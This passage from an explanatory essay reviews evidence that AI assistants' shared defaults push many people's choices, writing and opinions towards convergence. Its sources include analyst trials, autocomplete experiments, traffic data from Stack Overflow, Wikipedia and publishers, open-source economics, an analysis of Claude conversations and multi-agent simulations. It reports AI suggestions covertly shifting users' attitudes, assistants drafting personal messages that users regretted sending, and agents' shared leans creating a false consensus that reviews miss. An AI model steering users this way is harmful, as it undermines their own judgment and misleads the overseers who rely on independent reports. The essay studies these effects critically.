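A board can learn little from a single analysis about whether the agent's influence matters. Suppose 100 teams study the same question, and each must choose between yield per hectare and yield relative to costs. If every team tosses a coin, about 50 will choose yield per hectare, and 19 times out of 20 that number will fall between 40 and 60.

If each of 100 teams had an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and each team went along with its agent 86% of the time, about 86 teams would choose that measure.

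This result depends on the agents sharing a lean, as well as on the teams' willingness to follow them. If each team's agent got its opinion from a separate coin flip, as in the trial, all the teams could follow their agents 86% of the time and the total would still be about 50, because pushes towards yield per hectare would cancel pushes towards costs. A shared lean, like the assistant's on clinic deposits, doesn't cancel out, however many teams there are.

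The effect is stronger when an analysis involves several choices. If a team's four choices don't affect one another, the chance that it follows the agent on all four is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 55%. About 55 of the 100 teams would then make the same four choices, compared with about 6 if they tossed coins.

Suppose that yield per hectare shows a gain of 5% and yield relative to costs shows a gain of 2%. These figures are invented, but the trial's choices could move estimates by about this much. If the teams choose independently, half of the reports give 5% and half give 2%. Anyone who reads them all learns that the answer depends on what the board means by productivity, and can ask the board. If the teams share a lean toward yield per hectare, 86 reports out of 100 give 5% and 14 give 2%. The 14 look like outliers, and the average rises from 3.5% to almost 4.6%, above the board's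 threshold, although the evidence about the farms is the same.

Herdağdelen and colleagues warn, as IT之家 reports, that many teams using one model with the same default preferences could produce a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent. A board normally treats agreement among analysts as evidence because it assumes that they reached their views separately. If the analysts all consulted copies of one agent, the 86 reports may carry little more weight than a few.

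Checking the reports one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. KIberblick points out that a review looking only for mistakes will find nothing wrong with the choice, since it isn't a mistake. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary on the trial, Turner (2026) adds that a disclosure form asking people how much they relied on AI would probably miss the agent's influence too, because the analysts' own accounts mostly left the agent out.

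The calculation assumes that all the agents lean the same way. The assumption is nearly true for this task, since KIberblick reports that the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers didn't assign it an opinion. It won't be true for every question. In the study of immigration and public support for social policy, described in the previous section, the agents' methods varied at least as much as those of human teams.

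It also assumes that every team uses the same product, which isn't yet true of researchers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March. Only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, though 39% of economists used one that often. Of the frequent users, 86% used Claude Code, or about 17 in every 100 respondents. (The match with the trial's 86% is a coincidence.) If 17 of the 100 teams used one agent with a shared lean and the rest split evenly, about 56 teams would choose yield per hectare, which few readers would notice. But adoption was much higher among doctoral students and postdocs than among professors, and it has probably risen since the spring. The survey may overstate Claude's share, because the researchers recruited people by offering access to Claude accounts.

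The paper on the trial suggests that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering their own. Turner would write standing instructions telling the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Either might work, but the trial tested neither. Turner's proposal depends on users thinking to write the instructions, and the analysts who let 39% of the decisions pass without comment might not have written them.

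### Suggestions that appear while people write

Analysts in the trial could argue with the agent, but writers have much less opportunity to argue with an assistant that completes their sentences. It shows a few grey words after the cursor, and the writer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Each person wrote either alone or with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared whenever the writer paused. The researchers made people type at least one character between suggestions to stop them from rushing through by accepting everything.

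With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They chose more Western subjects, such as Western foods, and described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions saved time for both groups, but saved more for the Americans.

Unlike the trial with the analysts, this experiment used whatever lean GPT-4o already had. It also had a comparison group, the Indians who wrote alone, which the mock shop in the previous section lacked. But the groups were small, with 24 Indians writing alone and 36 with suggestions. The participants were also paid online workers who had to write at least 50 words on an assigned subject, and they may have accepted phrases that they would have rejected in a letter to a friend.

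People can ask a chatbot to write differently. Agarwal and colleagues note that an autocomplete tool built into another product offers no such option, and that Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge turn one on by default. An Indian writer who accepts a suggested phrase saves a few seconds and loses almost nothing, and no reader would object to one essay that sounds slightly American. Finding out whether published writing has become more alike requires data from outside the laboratory.

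Suggestions can affect opinions as well as style. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered suggestions biased towards one side. Both their writing and the views they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position.

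The shift in opinion was larger than when people read ready-made arguments, and it appeared across political topics and among people of all political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think the shift happens because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, which psychologists have found can change what a person thinks. Participants didn't notice that their opinions had changed. Telling them about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that such warnings had worked against misinformation.

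The researchers biased the suggestions on purpose, so the experiments don't show how biased ordinary assistants are on such issues. Participants also took the survey right after writing, and the change may fade.

If the effect lasts, it complicates Kahn's pledge test, which relies on people knowing what they would give to keep an option. Suppose an assistant with a slight lean towards buses completes a resident's sentences whenever she writes about the railway. After a year she may sincerely value the train less, and pledge less for it. A researcher who collected pledges like hers would conclude that the town had never much wanted the train, and couldn't tell from the answers that the assistant had influenced them.

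## Data from deployed systems: have the totals moved?

Riders in Ithaca left the train one trip at a time, and the railway could see the loss in its ticket revenue. Since late 2022, people have been asking AI systems questions they used to take to websites, and the websites' records show how much use they have lost. But sites differ in whether the loss threatens them, whether AI caused it, and whether the people who left would have paid to prevent it.

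### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public for free, so anyone who has the same problem later can find the answer. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the number of new questions in the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
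| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 986 new questions in September 2026, compared with a monthly average of 112,934 in 2022. The archive of about 24 million questions is still online, and these counts don't measure how many people read it.

The decline began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Malo and colleagues calculate that monthly questions fell by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022. Strict moderation may be one reason. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or unexplained negative votes.

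If the site had kept shrinking at its 2017–2022 pace of about 9% a year, it would still have received around 77,000 questions in September 2026. The actual figure is so much lower that AI assistants are probably the main cause of the difference. But extending a trend line is a weak test, because other things may also have changed after 2022.

Maria del Rio-Chanona and two co-authors ran a stronger test in 2024 by comparing Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's activity fell by about 25% within six months relative to those platforms, as Koren, Békés and colleagues report in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). That estimate covers only the start of the collapse. Some of the later fall was probably self-reinforcing, since experts have less reason to visit a site with few questions, and people stop asking when nobody replies.

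It is harder to tell whether programmers lost something they valued. Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to write a good question, while a chatbot would answer her in one. A public answer would also have saved 100 later readers five minutes each, but she sensibly asks the chatbot because those readers are strangers. If their chatbots answer equally well, nobody loses anything. The loss is limited to problems that assistants can't solve unless people have discussed them in public. The question counts don't show how common those problems are, and newcomers whose posts got no reply might not have pledged much to keep the site going.

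### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia's decline is much slower. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human pageviews were down roughly 8% from a year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025. The article argues that AI summaries probably don't explain the fall and suggests a deeper change between generations.

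Even counting human readers is difficult. Pew reports that bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and the Signpost author thinks filters miss many of them. If so, the charts overstate the number of human readers.

Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 important articles and compared their pageviews in the year to March 2026 with those in 2016–2019. Across eight languages, views had fallen by 26%. The English edition lost the least, about 15%, although English speakers have adopted AI assistants widely. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while in half the languages views of those on people and geography fell by less than 10%. The larger falls in technical subjects fit a move to chatbots, which are good at explaining theorems. Villa doesn't draw firm conclusions, but he thinks AI is probably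 the biggest factor, alongside social media, apps and changes to Google's search.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated one of these causes. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search results, to all users in the United States. It did not do so in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany, so the researchers compared search visits to the same 499,927 articles in the two languages.

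| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and the German ones kept 89.2%, so English traffic ended up about 5.5% lower than if it had followed the German trend (84.3 / 89.2 = 94.5%). The same comparison with French gives a fall of 4.8%. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

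The English edition's total fall was three times the 5.5% attributed to AI Overviews, so looking at that edition alone would have overstated their effect. Most of the drop also happened in the German edition, where AI Overviews had not arrived. But the comparison removes any effect that the two editions share. Germans had ChatGPT too, so if chatbots took the same proportion of readers from both editions, the 5.5% doesn't include that loss.

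The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.5%. In May, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cited an estimate of about 15% for English Wikipedia, apparently from an earlier version of the same research. The German and French comparisons assume that search visits would otherwise have moved in parallel, which they hadn't done perfectly even before the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the German result would hold if the later drift were up to 40% as large as the biggest drift before the launch, and the French result if it were up to 35% as large. When they tested a false launch date of March 2024, they found no significant effect, as expected.

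Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure. Google has argued that its summaries help people find useful pages. The effect is still most likely small, and it is an average that includes many searches with no summary.

Wikipedia isn't close to disappearing, but it depends on its readers as a railway depends on its passengers, because some readers become editors and some give money. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer editors and donors. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation (2026) calls the falls in pageviews and Google referrals "a structural shift". The evidence that editing has suffered is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2025 study in which popular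 new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, but signs of reduced editing were less clear.

Wikipedia also comes close to running Kahn's pledge test, because it asks its readers for donations. A reader who gives $5 a year gives some indication of what the site is worth to her beyond any single visit. But the appeal appears on Wikipedia's own pages, and people who read the same facts in an AI summary don't see it, so donations could fall even if people value the encyclopedia as much as before.

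### Publishers and AI summaries

Commercial websites rely more directly on each visit, because they sell advertising and subscriptions to the people who arrive. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited inside the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. This observational study does not establish that the overviews caused the difference. Google may show them mostly for simple questions, which people would often have settled from the results page anyway.

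A randomised trial can deal with that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. (This is a different Agarwal from the one who tested writing suggestions.) For some participants the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. More than 95% of those participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

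On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links when they saw the summary and 0.61 when it was hidden. The summaries cut clicks by about 38%, a figure the researchers later put at 39.8% in a ProMarket article. With the summaries hidden, people clicked almost as often on these searches as on searches that never triggered one (0.61 against 0.66). The simplicity of the questions therefore explains little of the gap in clicks between searches with and without summaries in this sample.

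Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. On these figures, outside websites lost roughly one click for every ten searches, or about 16% of the clicks they would otherwise have received from Google. The loss came entirely from searches where the summary was at the top of the page. All the participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the loss on phones could differ.

Industry data show falls of a similar size but lack a comparison group. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers that found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks of mid-2025. News sites may have lost less than sites on other subjects. PPC Land reports that health and education sites had the sharpest falls in advertising opportunities, while news publishers largely escaped. Its list of closed sites includes overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site that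 ran for 21 years. Bauer Media Group announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three pressures behind the closure.

Google made one large decision to put the summaries at the top of the page, and each person in the trial then made the small decision not to scroll further. Hiding the summaries didn't make people less satisfied with their searches or the quality of the results, so the publishers' loss came with no benefit to users that the researchers could measure.

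The trial also gives some indication of what people would give up to keep ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen sent every query from a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many more people in this group removed the extension, and some installed other software to restore a plain list of links. Their effort resembles a small pledge, but these people had lost their usual search page completely and noticed at once. A reader whose favourite reference site closes next year may never connect the closure with her searches.

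### Open-source software

Open-source developers let anyone use their code for free, and many earn a living from it indirectly. A programmer who reads the documentation may notice a paid product there, hire the developer for advice or recommend the project to others. None of this happens when an AI agent reads the documentation instead.

The best-known example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator, Adam Wathan, quoted by Koren and colleagues, says that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

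This case is also the closest of the four to a routine AI choice. When the clinic owner asks for a booking site, the agent picks the Tailwind toolkit and reads the instructions for her, and she doesn't know that Tailwind has a website. But the evidence is a single company's account with no comparison group. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so the lost readers may not be the whole explanation. Free competitors could have taken some of the sales.

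Koren and colleagues built a model to work out what would happen if many projects were in this position. Each user picks a software package and then either works with it directly or lets an AI agent do so. Let ζ be how useful the agent is compared with direct use, where 1 means equally useful. The share of users who go through the agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ),

where θ measures how readily people switch. With θ at 3.5, the value in the researchers' own illustration, an agent 20% less useful than direct use attracts 31% of users, and an agent 25% more useful attracts 69%. A fairly small improvement in AI can therefore move a large share of users.

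In the model, the number of packages that developers publish is proportional to what they earn per user. If only direct users bring in money, a rise in the agents' share from 31% to 69% cuts both average earnings and the number of packages by more than half. Agents also make new software cheaper to write, which encourages developers. But when developers can earn only from direct users, the lost income outweighs the saving in the long run, and users end up worse off despite having better tools.

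The result depends on that assumption about income. Large companies, which buy support contracts, accounted for more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022, and income from those contracts doesn't depend on who reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues also model a case in which developers use agents to write code but users still deal with projects directly, and in that case quality and users' welfare rise.

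So far, the supply of packages has grown. Malo and colleagues counted new packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Yearly growth averaged 26% before ChatGPT, fell to 1% between December 2022 and January 2025, and rose to 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On the Rust language's registry, growth went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Neither series has a comparison group, and spam may account for some of the new packages. New projects may also be less durable. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, the newer ones had a median of 4 contributors, against 167 for those that predated ChatGPT, although the older projects had far more time to recruit.

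Open source is the case where users would most plausibly have paid. Koren and colleagues estimate that developing the software costs about 0.1% of the value users get from it. If that is even roughly right, a tiny yearly pledge from each user would keep most useful projects going, but it is hard to collect pledges from people who don't know which packages they use.

Commercial software hasn't lost business in the same way. Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one product because it could build the function with coding agents. Those decisions may be too few or too small to show up in national totals yet.

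### Words that spread

A service can lose its customers without people's choices becoming more alike, so convergence, a fall in the variety of what people write, choose or study, needs separate evidence. The clearest evidence comes from vocabulary.

In 2025 Dmitry Kobak and co-authors published a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They compared each word's frequency with the frequency predicted from its earlier trend. After ChatGPT's release, style words such as "delves" became far more common than expected. From the size of the jump, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

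The comparison is only with earlier years, but the jump was abrupt and involved words unrelated to events in medicine. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but mostly by adding words for the disease and its treatment. It is hard to think of anything except AI that would lead thousands of unrelated researchers to start using the word "delve" in the same year.

Hiromu Yakura and co-authors looked for the same change in speech, using about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found an abrupt rise in words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts that an assistant wrote, but that explanation is less convincing for podcast conversations, where people seem to have picked the words up.

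These studies measure the spread of a few words, not a fall in variety. If an abstract "delves into" a question instead of "examining" it, its findings are no more like those of other abstracts. The change is also easy to reverse. In 2025 Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta reported that "delve" became less common in research papers soon after people began to point it out, although some less conspicuous words that AI systems favour kept spreading. Because the change in vocabulary has no threshold and causes no lasting loss, it doesn't meet the first of the four conditions for a harmful accumulated outcome.

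The words are more useful as evidence that a model's leanings can pass into millions of documents when people accept its phrasing, as the laboratory experiments suggested. No user asked for these words, and probably nobody at OpenAI decided that scientists should use them more. More important leanings, such as a preference for citing certain studies in an abstract, could spread the same way and would be much harder to spot.

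### What scientists study

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao and co-authors looked for convergence in research topics across 41.3 million natural science papers. They trained a language model to recognise the papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the use of AI narrowed the range of topics that scientists collectively studied by 4.63% and reduced their engagement with each other's work by 22%.

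The result has the same structure as Kahn's story. AI works best where data are plentiful, so each scientist benefits from moving to problems of that kind, and questions with little data attract fewer people even though nobody decides that science should neglect them. If the specialists in a neglected subject retire without students, the subject may also be difficult to revive.

The causal evidence is less firm than the size of the dataset suggests. The study compares scientists who use AI with those who don't, and the two groups may differ in funding, ambition and field. A researcher in a subject with plenty of data may publish more and also find AI more useful, without one causing the other. The papers also cover several decades, during which "AI" mostly meant specialised tools, such as image classifiers, that scientists deliberately chose to use. The study therefore provides little evidence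 about the routine choices that assistants now make while drafting a research plan.

It is also unclear whether scientists would reject this outcome. A narrowing of less than 5% might be worth accepting for faster progress on the remaining questions, or it might have removed the one topic that would have mattered most in 2040. The data can't show which.

### Software dependencies

Software should be a good place to look for convergence, because coding agents showed strong preferences in the tests described earlier and much of the world's code is public. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for signs of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had used one by February 2026.

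That figure shows how far agents could have moved the totals by then. Suppose agents chose the database in a quarter of new projects and picked one product 90% of the time, where programmers would have picked it 50% of the time. If programmers kept every choice the agents made, the product's share of all new projects would rise by 0.25 × 40, or 10 percentage points. A shift of that size would eliminate some rivals. But a project may have used an agent only to fix a bug, years after choosing its database, so the real effect could be much smaller.

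Robbes and colleagues counted projects that use agents but didn't examine which libraries those projects depend on, so their study can't show whether dependencies have become more concentrated. A test would compare the libraries in new projects that used agents with those in similar projects that didn't, but projects that didn't are hard to identify. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents leave traces in files and in the record of changes, but that these are partial and vary from one agent to the next. Users can also switch some of these traces off.

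The missing traces would hide part of any effect, and they would hide more of it if more programmers used agents without leaving a trace. If 60% of projects with agents use a library and 40% of projects without them do, the true gap is 20 points. If a quarter of the projects that seem to have no agent are really using one, 45% of that group will have the library, and the measured gap will be only 15 points.

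Open source was also very unequal already. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub projects have ever received a star, the site's bookmark. A study that found most new software relying on a few packages would therefore need earlier data to show that agents had increased this concentration. One possible warning sign is the dominance of a single agent. Malo and colleagues found that 87% of the 16.5 million public code changes that credited an AI tool in September 2026 credited Claude Code. But Claude Code adds the credit line unless users turn it off, so its true share is probably lower.

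### Conversations with Claude

All of these totals come from websites, papers or code. People's conversations with AI systems are harder to study because they are private. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, using Clio, a tool that sorts and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read them.

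They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave a person less in charge of her own life, and they defined three ways this could happen. A conversation has *reality distortion potential* if it could lead the user to false beliefs, *value judgment distortion potential* if she lets the assistant make a moral judgment for her, and *action distortion potential* if she lets it make a decision or take an action that depends on her values. They measured potential because a single transcript rarely shows what the user did afterward or what she truly values.

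They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub. It might nudge her into ranking economic needs above nature, contrary to her own values. Or she might know the facts and her own values but, short of time, ask it to draft her public comment, and the draft might misstate her position.

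Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable appeared in about one in 300. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or health and wellness than in technical ones. In one pattern, assistants wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them almost word for word. Some users later regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

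A low rate doesn't prove that a problem is small, because a rare event can still happen to many people. If one conversation in 2,000 had severe potential, and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be 600,000 such conversations every week. This is only an indication of scale, because ChatGPT's users may behave differently from Claude's, and one person may account for many conversations.

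Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models. Different people may have been leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more approval than average. This makes it harder to rely on user complaints to correct a bad default, because the people most affected were often pleased at the time.

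These harms differ from the one that worried Kahn. A man who sends a message that ends a friendship has been seriously harmed by a single conversation, and a good classifier can detect that. The clinic owner's conversation about her booking site would score zero on every measure, whether or not the assistant added a deposit.

The imagined forest comment lies between the two. If one resident's comment slightly misstates her view, it does little damage, and she might not notice. But if 500 residents each approve a draft from the same assistant, one that tends to soften objections, the council would conclude from their comments that the town was less opposed to the development than it was.

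## Simulations: what happens when the choices repeat

Traffic counts and word frequencies record one course of events over a few years. A simulation can run the same choices many times under different rules. The earlier formula for market share, d × k × (a − h), treats the assistant's share of picks as fixed. A simulation can let that share change, because an AI agent that sees the results of earlier choices may pick differently next time.

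### Groups that settle on one letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of one language model in a group and had random pairs play a game in which each player picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both players gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five games. The instructions described only two players and never mentioned a group.

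With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 also agreed on one letter, although no letter was better than another.

Some letters won more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to their own history. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose M 55% of the time. Without a bias, an agent with the mirror-image history would have chosen M 45% of the time, but it chose M 85% of the time. The bias then grew as agents met others that already leaned towards M.

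Most of the tests described earlier count what a single agent picks with an empty memory, so they would have missed this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that groups can even reverse a model's preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly identical individual tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her", and groups from the other two settled on "his".

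Group size also affected which option won. In small groups, early luck often decided the winner. In large groups, the luck averaged out and the model's bias decided it. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a group could still change its settled choice when they added enough agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

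Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be repeating what they read in training. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models answered as if they had a single partner. If every agent had stuck with its first match, different pairs would have stayed on different letters and the group would never have agreed on one.

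The reply is fairly convincing, but the dispute matters less for predicting AI agents' behaviour than people's, because agents that learned to agree from their training data still agree. The game's reward for matching is a bigger limitation, since real choices don't always have to match. Two neighbouring clinics can use different databases, though they need a common format for exchanging patient records.

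### Models that learn from people who learn from models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop that includes people. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models influence their users, and developers train the next models on what those users write and prefer. The paper suggests that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

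In the mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a new measurement with some random error and combines it with the assistant's estimate, which is built from what the users currently believe. Each user mistakenly treats the assistant as an independent source. Its answer partly repeats what she told it, so she counts the same evidence twice.

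Let λ₁ be the weight that the assistant gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as her own. On each trip around the loop, old evidence comes back multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and weights of 0.1, this is exactly 1. Below 1, the echoes fade and the measurements lead everyone to the truth. Above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so the random errors of the first few days outweigh all later measurements and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

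The result depends heavily on how much each user counts in training. A weight of 0.1 is low, so lock-in may look almost inevitable for an assistant with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If an assistant divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the assistant more than themselves.

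The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether people would remember Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't step down. Another copy of the model read all 100 opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average opinion about Ginsburg started near 0.5. After 200 rounds of this, the opinions were bunched around 0.9. Opinions on the other three topics also moved to one extreme.

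This is weak evidence about people. The agents received no new facts, and the researchers told them to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it. Copies of one model can also converge without any authority, as the letter game showed.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 people on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. An update also changes a model in many ways at once, so a fall in variety needn't mean that the model had learned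 from its users.

### A freight market

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a market where popular choices become less attractive, unlike in the letter game and the lock-in simulation. Every day for 30 days, 50 shippers (companies with goods to move) chose among 20 carriers (trucking companies). An AI agent made each shipper's choices, using a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

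Each shipper had one load a day. Its agent ranked three carriers from a list showing their prices, customer ratings and sizes. The load went to the top choice if that carrier had room, and otherwise to the next. If all three were full, the load stayed behind and the shipper bore the cost of the delay. The carriers together could handle 1.3 times the expected demand, so there was room for nearly every load if the agents spread their choices across carriers.

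Each day, a carrier's price moved by 10% of the gap between the demand it faced and its capacity, measured as a percentage of capacity, up to a ceiling. A carrier that could take 50 tons and received requests for 150 would raise its price by 20%. Deliveries also produced reviews, so only the carriers that shippers chose built up a track record.

The agents agreed strongly on the first day. With OpenAI's model and all 20 carriers on the list, the top carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The top three together received 79% on average. Claude and Gemini agents given the same carriers had the same most common first choice. The agents hadn't seen each other's choices, so they must have judged the list in similar ways.

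Most of this agreement faded within a week. The top three's share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the ceiling within 13 days.

Loads spread to other carriers mostly because the favourite carrier's trucks filled up. When Ezaki and colleagues cut the speed of price changes to a fifth, the favourite kept 41% of first choices on the second day instead of 23%, but by day 30 its share was between 15% and 17% at every speed they tried. The overflow also gave newcomers a chance. One carrier that was 90% reliable but began with a rating of 25% from four reviews carried 81 loads and ended with a rating of 84%.

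Shippers paid for this correction. The average price per ton per unit of distance rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' surplus, which is the value of their deliveries minus what they paid, fell by half.

The correction was also incomplete, and the top three carriers' final share varied across runs from about 31% to 69%. In one of the more concentrated runs, four carriers received no first choices in the last week. Some concentration was sensible, since shippers who cared most about reliability paid more for the most reliable carriers, while those who cared most about cost chose cheap ones.

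Ezaki and colleagues then changed what the platform showed or which agents used it.

| Change | Average final share of first choices held by the top three |
|---|---|
| None (ten runs, including the five described above) | 46% |
| Show each carrier's true reliability instead of its rating | 46% |
| Stop updating the ratings | 43% |
| Divide the shippers among three companies' models | 41% |
| Show how much room each carrier has left that day | 29% |

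Only the last change had an effect too large to be chance. It more than doubled the shippers' surplus, from 0.19 to 0.41, mainly because far fewer loads were left behind. Using three companies' models didn't clearly help, since all three preferred the same carrier. The reliability result is less informative, because an unreliable carrier in this market still delivered every load it accepted.

With OpenAI's model, the top three carriers' share also depended on the length of the list. It stayed between 26% and 31% when each agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer carriers, and was 43% when each saw all 20. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because if each shipper sees a random three of the 20 carriers, each carrier is visible to only 15% of shippers. But with Claude agents the share stayed between 25% and 31% however long the list was, so a company's choice of model can also affect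 the market.

### Choices that never fill up

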